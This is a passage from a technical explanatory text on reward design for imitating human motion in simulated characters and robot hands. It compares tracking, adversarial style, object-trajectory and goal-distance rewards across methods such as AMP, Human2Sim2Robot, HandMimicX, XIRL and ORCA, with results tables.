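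Simulation removes some of the remaining errors, because a character with weight can't hover or change pose instantly, but it doesn't remove errors that a body can reproduce. In a clip of a spinning kick, the pose estimator missed the extension of the performer's leg, and in a clip of a kip-up (a spring from lying on the back to standing), it got the arms wrong. The character failed to reproduce the real movement in both cases. Because the target for a tracking reward includes these errors, better training only brings the character closer to them. Someone who watched the original video to decide what to leave out could see a performer's quirks, but not these errors.

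### Matching a style without a timetable

DeepMimic and SFV both tie the character to a clock that sets its target pose at each moment. This works for one clip but becomes awkward with many, because something has to choose which clip to follow. DeepMimic can score the character against whichever of several clips it matches best at that moment. This worked for a set of walks and turns, but when the clips were very different, the character sometimes learned only some of them.

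Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed the clock. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors, and it is the style-matching method from the cup example. Its discriminator, the network that tells the character's motion from the recordings, receives pairs of successive moments and learns to output 1 for the recordings and −1 for the character. If D is its output for a pair, the character's style reward is

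max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

A pair receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator classifies it as recorded motion, 0.75 if the classification is uncertain (D = 0), and 0 if the discriminator classifies it with high confidence as the character's. The two networks train in alternation, so the discriminator has to detect subtler differences as the character improves.

The discriminator's inputs are joint angles and speeds, the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body, and the speed of the pelvis. None of these depends on where the character is in the room or how far through a clip it should be. Each pair covers a thirtieth of a second, so the reward hardly restricts the order of longer actions. For one task, Peng and colleagues supplied separate clips of people walking and punching, but none of anyone walking up to something and punching it. With style and task weighted equally, the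 character learned to walk to a distant target and then punch it. Characters trained with clips of people getting up also learned to tuck into a roll when they fell forwards, though none of the clips showed this.

The style reward allows much less flexibility for movements that the recordings lack. In another task the character had to travel at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. The table gives the share of the maximum task reward that the character earned, averaged over three training runs.

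| Recordings used for style | Task score |
|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

When trained on all three kinds of recording, the character walked at low speeds, jogged at around 2.5 metres per second and ran at around 4.5. When trained only on walking recordings, it never broke into a run and so failed to reach the higher speeds. Peng and colleagues left out the running clips to find out whether the changes of gait came from the style reward or the task reward. A designer who had no running clips would unintentionally get the same restriction.

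Deliberately odd styles carry over just as reliably. A character trained on a single 18-second clip of someone shambling like a zombie learned to shamble while carrying out its task. When dribbling a football to a target, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.78 for a character trained on ordinary walking and running clips.

AMP also reproduces a single clip less exactly than tracking does. Peng and colleagues measured how far the character's joints were from their recorded positions, after aligning the motion with the clip in time so that running early or late wouldn't count against AMP.

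| Motion | Average error, tracking | Average error, AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Backflip | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Sideflip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

Tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 motions tested. In the front flip, AMP's character tended to shuffle forwards to avoid falling instead of flipping. A tracking method can discourage this by ending the attempt when the pose strays too far from the reference, but AMP has no specific reference pose for each moment. With a large set of clips, AMP's character may also settle on a few of the recorded behaviors and ignore others that would suit the task better.

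Peng and colleagues also trained characters for several tasks without recordings. Those characters scored about as well on the tasks as AMP's but moved much less naturally. So a style reward needn't lower task scores much if the recordings include movements that suit the task.

### Making style give way to the task

When they don't, equal weights can leave the character stuck with the wrong style, as the walking-only character was. One remedy is to set a minimum task score and ask for the best style among policies that reach it:

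maximize S subject to G ≥ G_min

Here S is the style score, G is the task score and G_min is the minimum task score. A standard way to train the character is to maximize S + λ(G − G_min), raising λ while G is below G_min and lowering it when G is above. The designer sets the minimum task score instead of guessing a weight. If the minimum for the walking-only character were 0.8, λ would keep rising until the character moved faster than any of its recordings, which would somewhat lower its style score.

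For the pitcher, the designer should set a minimum for how closely the character copies the pitch and then maximize hits, rather than set a minimum hit rate. The character that copied the pitch hit 75% of its targets, so requiring 90% might well push it into running with the ball.

The minimum can apply to every attempt or only to the average, and the choice can change which behavior wins. In the earlier case, an adapted carry scores 0.50 on both imitation and result, and no weighted sum makes it the winner. If every attempt must score at least 0.50 on the result, the adapted carry wins, because the exact copy fails the test and sliding the cup scores only 0.10 on imitation. If only the average must reach 0.50, a policy can make an exact copy in half its attempts and slide the cup in the rest. That policy averages 0.50 on the result and 0.525 on imitation, so it narrowly beats the adapted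 carry even though no single attempt is what the user wants.

Multiplying the two scores also favors attempts that do reasonably well on both. The adapted carry then gets 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for the exact copy and 0.10 for sliding. But when one score is close to zero, improving the other earns almost nothing, which makes early training harder. Neither a minimum nor a product is better than a weighted sum at separating quirks from the manner we want.

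### Copying a video that nobody filmed

*DeVI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind to train a simulated person to handle objects. The demonstrations come from a video-generating model, which is given a rendered picture of a person and an object in a simulator, along with a written prompt describing what the person should do. A clip takes about ten minutes to generate on one graphics card.

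The reward multiplies a score for tracking the person's body and fingers, a score for the object's motion, and a score for touching the object when the person in the video does. A second model detects contact in each frame. The object's score uses points on its surface that software tracks across the 2D video frames. During training, the method projects the simulated object into the same camera view and compares the points. This comparison doesn't determine the object's distance from the camera, so the learner can use any distance that works physically and matches the video from that angle.

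The target is looser because estimates of depth from a single camera are poor. On 100 motion-capture sequences where the object's true path was known, three methods for recovering the full path misplaced the object by an average of 22 to 40 centimetres, which is too inaccurate for closing a hand around a cup. Kim and colleagues then trained policies on ten generated videos. Nine of the ten succeeded with the flat-image target, compared with one of the ten for each full-path method.

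An ablation suggests that errors in the human pose matter just as much. The system estimates the body and hands separately, and combining the estimates left the hands misaligned with the object. Kim and colleagues correct this by adjusting the motion to fit the video and requiring the hand named in the prompt to touch the object's starting position at least once. Without the correction, only one of the ten policies succeeded. In DeVI, the prompt specifies which hand should hold the can, so the system can detect that a reconstruction is wrong if that hand misses the can. SFV had no such outside information to check its estimates against.

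"Success" here means that the joints stayed within 20 centimetres of the reconstructed motion on average and that the object's outline overlapped sufficiently with its outline in the video. This measures how well the character copied, but doesn't directly test whether, for example, the apple ended up in the basket. Ten videos also provide little evidence of how often the method would work on a new object.

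Kim and colleagues ran a further test on 30 motion-capture recordings that captured the object's full path accurately. Of the policies trained with the flat-image target, 14 met their stricter standard of success, compared with 6 when the reward tracked the object's full position and orientation. They suggest that the full target constrains the learner too tightly. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in how steeply the reward fell with error and in when an attempt ended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the looser target.

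No one performed the motion in a generated video, so a designer can't appeal to a demonstrator's intentions to decide which parts matter. A flourish that wasn't in the prompt still becomes part of the target. A designer could generate many clips from one prompt and keep only what they have in common, as K-VIL does with filmed demonstrations, and this would be cheaper than filming ten people. But any quirk that the video model produced in every clip would then look essential.

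Most of DeVI's results are in simulation, although Kim and colleagues also used generated first-person videos to plan movements for a real robot arm and hand. For whole bodies, they cite ASAP (2025), a project on agile skills for humanoid robots, as an example of imitating human motion from video without objects. According to its full title, ASAP aims to align simulation with real-world physics. A real robot's motors and footing differ from the simulator's, so a motion that the simulated robot tracks well can still make the real one fall, a problem that animated characters never face.

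## Robot hands: following the fingers, the object or only the final position

A simulated character that tracks a motion badly usually falls over, while a robot hand drops the object or never gets hold of it. Unlike in walking, the fingers and the object move separately, so the designer can reward following the fingers, the object or both, or reward only the object's final position. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a single task. Its system, Human2Sim2Robot, learns from one video and then runs on a physical arm and hand.

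### From one video to a physical hand

The camera records depth as well as color. The researchers also scan the object and the workspace with 3D scanning apps, which takes a few minutes, and build a copy of both in a simulator. Software then fits the object's scanned shape to each frame of the video to find its trajectory.

A second network estimates the pose of the person's hand. By itself it can misplace the hand by 20 to 30 centimetres, so the system shifts the estimate to match the depth measurements. This works less well once the fingers wrap around the object and the camera can't see them.

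Human2Sim2Robot avoids most of this problem by using the person's hand pose from only one frame. To choose that frame, it finds when the object first moves faster than 5 centimetres per second and goes back a fixed number of frames. The paper gives this number as 10 in one place and 30 in another, which would be a third of a second or a full second. Because the choice depends on when the object moves, not when the hand touches it, the fingers may already be in contact. Retargeting then places the robot's middle knuckle where the person's was and bends the robot's fingers to match the person's fingertip positions as closely as possible. The robot hand, an Allegro, has four fingers and is much larger than a human hand.

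The reward at each moment depends only on the object:

exp(−10 · d)

To calculate d, the program attaches three imaginary points to the object, each 20 centimetres from its centre along a different axis. It measures how far each point is from its position at the same stage of the video and adds the three distances. An object 1 centimetre out of place scores 0.74, and one 5 centimetres out scores 0.22. An object in the right place but turned 10 degrees about one axis scores 0.50. For the full cup, this score is much stricter than DeepMimic's joint-angle score, which is 0.94 for the same tilt.

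The hand pose determines only how each attempt starts. The simulator randomly shifts the object by up to 10 centimetres from its original position and turns it by up to 20 degrees. It puts the robot's hand beside the object in roughly the demonstrated pose. An attempt ends early if the object strays too far from its demonstrated trajectory or the palm is more than 25 centimetres from the object.

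Lum and colleagues also chose the hand's controls to encourage human-like grasps. The policy outputs five numbers, each of which moves many of the hand's 16 joints together, so it can't try every hand shape that the reward would allow.

Training runs 4,096 simulated robots at once and takes 5 to 24 hours on one graphics card. This is about 600 million steps, or more than a year of practice for a single robot. The simulator randomly varies weight, friction and size and occasionally shoves the object, so the policy doesn't come to depend on exact values that the real world won't match. The physical robot then uses the policy without further training, while a camera tracks the object.

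### A plate too flat to pick up

In the hardest task, a plate lies flat on a table beside a fixed box. The plate is too large for the hand to grasp directly, so the person in the video tilts it up against the side of the box, lifts it and stands it in a dish rack. Lum and colleagues trained learners in simulation with four versions of the reward, using three random seeds for each.

| Where the reward wants the plate at each moment | Result |
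|---|---|
| Where the person had it | Learned fastest and earned the most reward |
| In the rack from the start | Tried to move the plate straight there and struggled to pick it up |
| On a straight line from the table to the rack | Got stuck in the same way |
| At a few points from the person's trajectory | Learned the task more slowly and moved jerkily |

The reward causes the jerky movement. With only a few points, the target stays still for a while and then jumps, so a plate that moves smoothly is off target most of the time. The straight line has a different problem because it requires the plate to rise immediately, before the hand can grasp it.

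Rewarding only the final position is harder to fault. We can call a reward correct if the policy that earns the most from it does what the user wants. If the user just wants the plate in the rack, rewarding the final position is correct, because the only way to earn the full reward is to tilt the plate, lift it and rack it. But training may not find the policy that earns the most, because it can only favor movements the learner has already tried.

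For example, suppose a learner starts out tilting the plate up by luck once in 100 attempts, lifting a tilted plate once in 100, and racking a lifted plate once in 100. If only racking the plate earns a reward, the learner gets one about once in a million attempts. The 600 million steps of a training run contain about four million ten-second attempts, so it would succeed about four times. If tilting the plate also earns a reward, the learner should get that reward within the first few hundred attempts. Once it can tilt the plate reliably, it needs only about 100 more attempts to lift it by luck. The numbers are invented, but the chances multiply like this in any task whose steps must happen in order.

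The final-position reward in the experiment gives partial credit for distance, which can mislead the learner. If the plate were already turned the right way, it would score 0.0001 at 30 centimetres from its final position, 0.002 at 20 centimetres and 0.05 at 10 centimetres. The reward rises along the direct route, so the learner keeps trying that route. Working the plate up against the box raises the reward only after a long time, and Lum and colleagues found that the learner didn't explore this approach.

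The main argument for keeping some of the process, even when the user cares only about the result, is that the demonstration shows the learner a useful intermediate step it would be unlikely to find for itself. This argument is about exploration, so it doesn't justify keeping features such as the detour around the chair, which don't make the result easier to discover.

The plate experiment also doesn't imply that the process has to stay in the reward, because it didn't test the alternatives. A designer could start some attempts with the plate already upright, as DeepMimic starts its characters in mid-air, and reward only the final position. The designer could also reward the demonstrated trajectory at first and phase that reward out, or use potential-based shaping to reward improvement in the match to that trajectory.

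The size of the gap between the reward curves is also hard to interpret, because each version defines the reward differently. If each curve shows the learner's own reward, the scales don't match. If they all show how closely the motion matches the demonstrated trajectory, the comparison favors the learner that was rewarded for that match. The failure of two of the learners to pick up the plate is better evidence.

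### What the fingers added

Lum and colleagues also trained a learner that received the object reward plus an equally weighted reward for keeping its fingertips where the person's had been. It learned the task more slowly than the learner that followed only the object, because at first it mostly improved its finger tracking, which didn't always help with the plate. By the end of training it did not do substantially better. Another version replayed the retargeted hand motion and learned corrections to it. That version did much worse because the estimated motion was too inaccurate to be a good starting point.

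The single hand pose, however, mattered a lot. Learners did substantially worse when they started from a resting position away from the plate, or from the demonstrated pose moved 20 centimetres back. Those that started with an open hand 5 centimetres above the plate did slightly better than these two but never learned the task. So being close to the plate wasn't enough, and the learner benefited from starting on the side from which the person had tilted it.

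From that start, the robot found its own way to use its fingers. The person raised the plate with the ring and little fingers before gripping it. The robot tilted the plate with its ring finger, then clamped it between its index and middle fingers, which suited its larger hand.

The curves measure reward, and the object reward doesn't depend on how closely the robot's hand imitates the person's. A robot could carry the full cup along the demonstrated path with a finger in the water and lose no reward. The results therefore don't show that copying the person's manner has no value. Someone who cares how the robot holds the cup would prefer a learner that tracks the fingers, even if it earns no more reward for moving the object.

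The finger-tracking result also depends on how accurately software estimates finger positions. The estimates are worst during the grasp, when the plate hides part of the hand and finger positions would be most informative. The extra reward may have failed to help because its targets were wrong, and more accurate recordings might change the result.

### Seven tasks on a physical arm

Lum and colleagues tested the trained policies on a physical robot, with ten attempts at each of seven tasks: pushing a snack box, pushing a plate, tipping the box onto its side, holding a pitcher over a saucepan, pushing the box and then tipping it, racking a plate that was already upright, and carrying out the full plate sequence. Tasks with several stages were scored with partial credit. In the plate sequence, for example, tilting alone scored one third, and tilting and lifting scored two thirds.

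| Alternative method | Lead of Human2Sim2Robot |
|---|---|
| Replaying the retargeted hand motion | 67 points |
| Replaying it after adjusting for the object's new position | 55 points |
| Behavior cloning | 68 points |

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in a set of demonstrations. Here the researchers generated 30 demonstrations from the one video by shifting the object and adjusting the hand motion to match. The paper gives the leads as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Plain replay failed at most tasks, so a score 67% higher than replay's would still be low, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the results.

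These leads are large, but the choice of reward isn't the only difference between the methods. The two replay methods can't react when the object slips, and none of the three alternatives practised in simulation. The physical tests show that trial and error with an object reward works much better than converting a noisy hand motion directly into commands. They didn't include a policy that learned to follow the fingers by trial and error.

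One of the success criteria did depend on how the robot did the task, because it required lifting the pitcher by its handle. The reward has no term for the handle, but the starting pose presumably made that grip likely, since it put the robot's hand where the person's had been.

Some failures occurred because the object tracker lost track of the object. Others occurred because the policy had learned to exploit errors in the simulator, such as unrealistic friction between the object and the table. An accurate object trajectory doesn't prevent this, because a movement that relies on these errors can still follow the trajectory perfectly in simulation.

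### Following the object without a hand pose

*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) does not use the person's hand motion at all. The robot, a Franka arm with a gripper, earns more reward as the object gets closer to the next position and orientation in the demonstrated trajectory. It also gets a general bonus for moving the gripper near the object. The target advances only when the robot gets the object there, so the robot doesn't have to match the person's timing.

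X-Sim trains one policy in simulation, where the policy can use the exact positions of objects. It then renders that policy's successful attempts as images, with varied lighting and camera angles, and trains a second policy to choose actions from images alone. The second policy controls the real robot.

The researchers tested X-Sim on five tasks, including placing a shoe on a rack and inserting a mug, with ten attempts at each. They measured progress with partial credit for approaching the object, grasping or turning it, and finishing. One alternative tracked the person's hand relative to the object and moved the gripper along the same path. It did well in a kitchen setting, where the person and the robot could move in similar ways, but broke down in a tabletop setting, where the arm couldn't reproduce some of the movements. In the settings with the greatest mismatch, X-Sim made over 30%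 more progress, though Dan and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points. As in Human2Sim2Robot's physical tests, the alternative had no practice in simulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the object instead of the hand.

X-Sim worked without a starting hand pose, while the plate learner failed without one, probably in large part because their tasks differ. A gripper that gets close to a shoe or a mustard bottle has a reasonable chance of grasping it, so the bonus for approaching may be enough guidance. An open hand directly above a flat plate is also close to the object but has nothing to grasp there.

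Dan and colleagues compared their method, X-Sim, with Human2Sim2Robot on one task, arranging a letter. X-Sim reached 83.3% progress and Human2Sim2Robot 43.3%. Both methods reward the motion of the object, so the gap is little evidence about the choice of reward. Dan and colleagues attribute it to small errors in the continuous estimate of the object's position that Human2Sim2Robot's final policy needs. X-Sim's final policy works from images instead.

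### When finger detail helped

Imitating human finger motion helped most where the task reward gave almost no guidance. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 recordings of people handling objects to train a network that predicts where a person's fingertips will go next from their recent positions and the objects' shapes and locations. During robot training, the network receives the *robot's* recent fingertip positions instead, and the robot gets more reward the closer its fingertips come to the prediction. The robot doesn't have to follow a fixed timetable, as it would in DeepMimic, because if it misses an object, it gets a new prediction based on where its hand is now.

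In the lifting tasks, the task reward starts only once the robot has lifted the object and is moving it towards the goal. Even a trained policy took about 130 steps to reach that point. Learners with the task reward alone failed. Learners that also tracked the predicted fingertips did about as well as learners with a detailed hand-written reward, which had separate terms for reaching, lifting and carrying. This held for lifting an object, lifting one from clutter and opening a cabinet. When throwing an object into a container, the fingertip-tracking learners did slightly worse than those with the hand-written reward but still usually succeeded, even though the human recordings contained no throwing.

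How the method used the recordings also mattered. Singh and colleagues tried a style reward similar to AMP's and, separately, training on retargeted human motions. Neither approach learned from the sparse task reward, but both did well when they also had the detailed reward. All of these tests were in simulation.

The fingertip predictions solve the same exploration problem as the plate's trajectory, so they may be unnecessary when the learner already follows an object. Hong and Zhang (2026) come closer to testing this in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*. Their network predicts the motion of the hand and the object together, and the robot earns reward for following both. For comparison, they trained a version that replaced these two rewards with one for moving the palm towards the object. Both versions also included a reward for touching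 the object and a large reward for success.

| Task in simulation | Following hand and object | Moving towards the object |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping and lifting | 84% | 35% |
| Opening hinged objects | 66% | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle | 66% | 61% |

In the second row, the reward was again correct but the learner couldn't use it. Opening the object earned by far the most reward, but a learner that was only guided towards the object never learned to open it. The gap nearly disappears in the third row, where the researchers switched off the reward for following the predicted hand whenever that hand would have hit the obstacle. Oddly, the simpler reward did better with an obstacle than without one, so the rows aren't fully comparable.

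Hong and Zhang also removed the object term alone, and learning slowed sharply, which shows that following the hand was a poor substitute for following the object. They didn't remove the hand term alone, so we can't tell how much of the 49-point gain in grasping came from following the fingers.

*HandMimicX* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what the hand adds. Its system also learns from a single video, filmed from the person's own viewpoint. It extracts the hand's shape, its position relative to the object and the parts that touch the object, all at the moment of first contact. The learner earns reward for staying close to this grip while it moves the object to a series of random targets. Training doesn't directly use the object's path in the video, so the detour around the chair wouldn't affect what the learner practises. But the reward for the hand's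 shape covers the finger joints, so a little finger raised at first contact would become part of the grip the learner is rewarded for copying.

An attempt counted as a success if the object reached five targets in a row. The score didn't depend on how human the hand looked.

| Task in simulation | With the demonstrated grip | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging an umbrella | 83.9% | 64.1% | +19.8 |
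| Standing a spray bottle upright | 81.9% | 64.5% | +17.4 |
| Moving a cup to a rack | 84.9% | 69.7% | +15.2 |
| Hammering a nail | 90.5% | 78.3% | +12.2 |
| Lifting a pepper | 87.8% | 75.9% | +11.9 |
| Sweeping debris | 85.7% | 79.4% | +6.3 |
| Placing an eggplant | 92.9% | 92.5% | +0.4 |
| Stacking bowls | 75.2% | 76.6% | −1.4 |
| Average | 85.4% | 75.1% | about +10 |

A good grip may matter more for objects that are awkward to hold and turn, such as an umbrella, than for an eggplant. Eight tasks aren't enough to be confident about this, and sweeping, which also uses a tool, gained less than lifting a pepper did. The simulation also measured less than the task names suggest. For "hammering a nail", the robot had to move a hammer through five positions, but it didn't have to hit anything.

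Gao and colleagues removed the demonstrated grip as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether finger shape, hand position or contact was responsible. They tested each policy in 4,096 simulated environments, but as with DeepMimic's 100 trials, this doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ. On a physical robot, the full system succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts, but they didn't run a physical test without the grip. They also show pictures in which the hands look more natural than those of two rival methods, but they didn't measure how natural the hands are.

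The results of HandMimicX and the plate experiment can be reconciled. HandMimicX rewards a single grip, the one at first contact, when the camera can usually still see the fingers fairly well. In the plate experiment, the learner that gained nothing from finger tracking was following a whole sequence of estimated positions, many of them from frames in which the fingers were hidden. Both that learner and the one without finger tracking had also already been given a good starting hand pose.

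Motion capture makes it more practical to follow the fingers throughout. *MANIPTRANS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for tasks that need careful coordination, such as putting the cap on a pen. The method first trains a policy to copy hand motions with no object present. It then trains a second policy to correct the first one's actions, with added rewards for following the object and pressing on it where the person did. Training starts with no gravity and very high friction in the simulator, which makes objects easy to hold, and gradually brings both to realistic values.

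| Method | One-handed success | Two-handed success |
|---|---|---|
| Retargeting without learning | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 34.3% | 12.1% |
| Retargeting with learned corrections | 47.8% | 13.9% |
| ManipTrans | 58.1% | 39.5% |

Learning to copy hands first clearly helped, especially with two hands, but this doesn't show that a finger reward helps the robot move objects. Success required the fingertips to be within 6 centimetres of the person's on average and the object to be within 3 centimetres and 30 degrees of its recorded path, so a robot that capped the pen perfectly with a different grip could have failed. The learner that started from scratch was also rewarded for following the recorded motion, so the 24-point gain with one hand comes from the two-stage training, not from adding fingers to the reward.

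That criterion makes sense for Li and colleagues because they wanted to turn human recordings into a large collection of human-like robot motions. Their method needs someone to match 21 points on the human hand with points on the robot's, and Singh and colleagues likewise match fingertips to fingertips. Such matching is straightforward for a five-fingered robot hand and manageable for a four-fingered one, but a two-fingered gripper has no obvious counterpart for most of the points.

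## Learners whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's

A learner with a different body sometimes needs different steps as well as different finger positions. In an example from Zakka and colleagues, a person putting five pens into a cup can scoop up all five and drop them in together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Copying the pens' motion instead of the fingers' doesn't help, because the pens in the video move together and the gripper can't move them that way.

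Zakka and colleagues also filmed people moving five pens into a mug and then into a glass, using bare hands, gloves and household tools. The task took an average of 10.8 seconds with a whole hand, 27.8 with tweezers and 38.1 with a set of clamps. After 11 seconds, people using a whole hand have usually finished, while those using tweezers are less than halfway through.

### Comparing images at the same moment

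An earlier method could cope with a robot that looks different from a person, but not with one that works at a different pace. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring drinks with two smartphones at different angles. Their network learns from three images at a time: a moment of the pour (a), the same moment from the other phone (p), and another moment of the same recording (n). Training adjusts the network until

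‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + margin < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The network f turns an image into 32 numbers. The two simultaneous images look different but show the same event, so the network learns to ignore the camera angle. Images from neighbouring moments look almost the same, so it also has to pick up small changes, such as the level of liquid in the cup.

The reward compares the robot's image at step t with frame t of the demonstration:

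−a · ‖w − v‖² − b · √(c + ‖w − v‖²)

In this formula, w and v are the network's outputs for the robot's image and the video frame, and a, b and c are constants. The squared term gives strong guidance when the two outputs are far apart, and the square root keeps the reward sensitive when they are close.

A physical robot arm learned from one video of a person pouring liquid how to pour beads. It poured consistently after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, which is very few for trial and error. Training the network took about an hour of footage, a third of which showed robot arms handling cups. Versions of the network trained without matching the two camera views failed.

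Pouring suits this reward because a robot arm can tip a cup about as fast as a person. A gripper moving pens would fall behind the demonstrator within seconds, and the reward would keep penalizing it for lateness even if it were working as well as its body allows.

### Learning which frames correspond

XIRL, the goal-distance method by Zakka and colleagues, does without the shared clock. Its encoder, the network that turns images into numbers, learns by temporal cycle-consistency, which Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*. Training repeats these steps:

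1. Pick a frame from one video, such as frame 40 of a video with tweezers.
2. Find the closest frame in another video, such as one with a bare hand, by comparing the encoder's outputs.
3. From that frame, find the closest frame back in the tweezers video.
4. Penalize the encoder by the squared gap between the starting frame and the final one. Landing on frame 40 costs nothing, frame 42 costs 4, and frame 90 costs 2,500.

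In practice, steps 2 and 3 use a weighted average of all the frames, with much more weight on close ones. If the program picked only the closest frame, its choice would jump suddenly from one frame to another, leaving training no gradual improvement to follow. Dwibedi and colleagues also describe a version that treats every wrong frame as equally wrong. They prefer a penalty that grows with the distance from the correct frame, since landing on a neighbouring frame is a much smaller mistake than landing at the other end of the video.

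Nobody has to label which frames correspond. The penalty falls when the encoder registers changes that happen in all the videos, such as pens disappearing from the table. A little finger that stays raised throughout doesn't help to locate a frame within the task, so training does little to make the encoder register it. The same is true of constant features that the user wants the learner to copy. If every demonstrator keeps a full cup level from start to finish, the reward may not change when the learner tips the cup. But a quirk that everyone shows at one particular stage, such as tapping the cup before lifting it, does help to locate a frame and may well affect the reward.

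After training, XIRL's reward is the negative squared distance from the current frame to the average of the videos' final frames. XIRL divides this reward by the average distance at the start of the videos to keep it in a workable range.

A learned distance can track progress better than a physical one. In the plate task, tilting the plate against the box hardly brings it closer to the rack. But an encoder trained on many videos of that task would probably place a tilted plate closer to the goal than a flat one, because the tilted plate always comes later in the videos. Cycle-consistency doesn't guarantee this, because it draws matching frames together without requiring the distance to the last frame to shrink steadily. Zakka and colleagues plotted their encoder's outputs for four videos and found that the distance tracked progress well.

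### Four bodies sweeping debris

To test XIRL, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a flat simulated world in which a learner pushes three pieces of debris into a zone at the top. The learner's body is either a stick, in one of three lengths, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all three pieces at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one by one. The researchers trained each body on the true score, then recorded 1,000 of its successful runs as demonstrations.

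| Body | Mean length of demonstrations | Limit per attempt in training | Total training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 steps | 50 steps | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 59.9 steps | 100 steps | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 81.7 steps | 100 steps | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 110.8 steps | 100 steps | 500,000 |

On these figures, a gripper working at its demonstrated pace would often run out of time.

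In the first experiment, the demonstrator had the same type of body as the learner. Learners needed fewer attempts with XIRL's reward than with any of the four alternatives. In a blog post about the work, *Robot See, Robot Do* (2022), Zakka and Zeng report a roughly two- to fourfold advantage over some of the alternatives for the short stick and the gripper.

In the second experiment, the encoder trained on three of the bodies, and the fourth learned from the resulting reward. XIRL again did better than the alternatives. It also learned at least as fast as a learner given the true score, which counts the pieces in the zone only at the end of an attempt and so creates the same exploration problem as in the plate task. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over five training runs, without a table of final success rates.

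The comparison between XIRL and time-contrastive networks tests two ways of training an encoder. Both used XIRL's goal-distance reward, so the results don't show that goal distance beats a shared clock. This version of time-contrastive networks also lacked the second camera, which had been essential for pouring. Another alternative comes closer to testing the role of timing, because it trains its encoder by pairing frames as if all bodies worked at the same rate. It did worse than XIRL, as we would expect with bodies whose average times differ by a factor of more than two.

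### From human video to a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues also trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing a puck to a target, then used the resulting reward to train a simulated robot arm. They compared XIRL with RLV, an earlier method that needs people to label matching frames in human and robot recordings. They report that XIRL reached 80% of full performance about 85% faster. But they took the RLV results from the RLV paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, so some of the gap may not come from the reward. The human demonstrators also seem to have deliberately moved like the robot, which makes this an easy test of learning across different bodies.

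The pen videos are a harder case, but Zakka and colleagues used them only to score recorded attempts. Attempts that left the pens in the mug scored about half as much as those that finished the task, and attempts that dropped the pens beside the glass scored little. These scores are sensible, but they don't show whether a robot could learn the task from them, since a learner tries many things that no demonstrator did.

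### What goal distance leaves out

XIRL scores only the distance to the goal, so the learner can go around either side of an obstacle or move the pens in any order. The gripper needs this freedom, but it also means that XIRL can't enforce a step that leaves no trace in the final image. If a robot puts the pens straight into the glass without using the mug, the final image is just as good, and the robot may well get more reward because it reaches the goal sooner.

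The final frames also have to show success. They did in the experiments, because the researchers had discarded failures. If a video continues until the person picks up the glass and leaves, its last frame moves the average away from the intended result. If success isn't visible, such as whether a lid is screwed tight or just resting in place, choosing a different final frame won't help.

### Keeping the order but not the timing

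A reward can also require the learner to follow the demonstrated steps in order while letting it take as long as it needs on each. X-Sim's reward does this for a single object. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does it for whole images.

The starting point is a common method called optimal transport, which treats the video and the learner's attempt as two unordered sets of frames. It pairs frames to make the total difference between them as small as possible, while giving every video frame an equal share of the attempt. Dynamic time warping, an older method from speech recognition, keeps the pairs in order but lets any number of the learner's frames match the same video frame.

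Suppose a video has three frames, in which a person touches a red button, a green one and a blue one. The robot's attempt lasts six moments, and each pair of frames either matches or doesn't. The table below gives the number of mismatched pairs for the first two methods, so lower is better. The last column gives the total reward from ORCA, the method Huey and colleagues propose, so higher is better.

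| Attempt | Optimal transport | Time warping | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R G B B B B | 2 | 0 | 4.11 |
| R R G G B B | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| B B G G R R | 0 | 4 | 0.06 |
| R G G G G B | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Optimal transport gives a perfect score to the attempt that touches the buttons in reverse. It also penalizes the quick attempt in the first row for not spending two moments on each button, so its score still depends on timing even though it ignores order. Time warping detects the reversal, but it scores a robot that waits at the green button until the last moment as highly as one that finishes early. A robot that never left the green button would have only one mismatch.

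ORCA calculates how well the attempt has covered the video so far. P(t, j) is the similarity between the learner's image at moment t and video frame j. It is 1 for a perfect match, and the table assumes 0.1 for a mismatch. The coverage of the first j frames by moment t is

C(t, j) = max{C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)}

The learner keeps any coverage it has earned, and it can cover a frame well only if it has covered the earlier ones. For a video of n frames, the reward at each moment is C(t, n − 1) × P(t, n), which is high only when the learner has covered the earlier frames in order and is now at the last one. In the first row of the table, the robot earns 0.01 at red, 0.1 at green and then 1 at every moment it stays at blue, so ORCA also favors reaching blue sooner.

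Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with a robot arm. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at normal speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. A score of 1 means the learner spent as much time in a successful state as the demonstrator.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 |
| Ticking off frames in order once the match is close enough | 0.16 |
| Optimal transport limited to frames at a similar stage | 0.11 |
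| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
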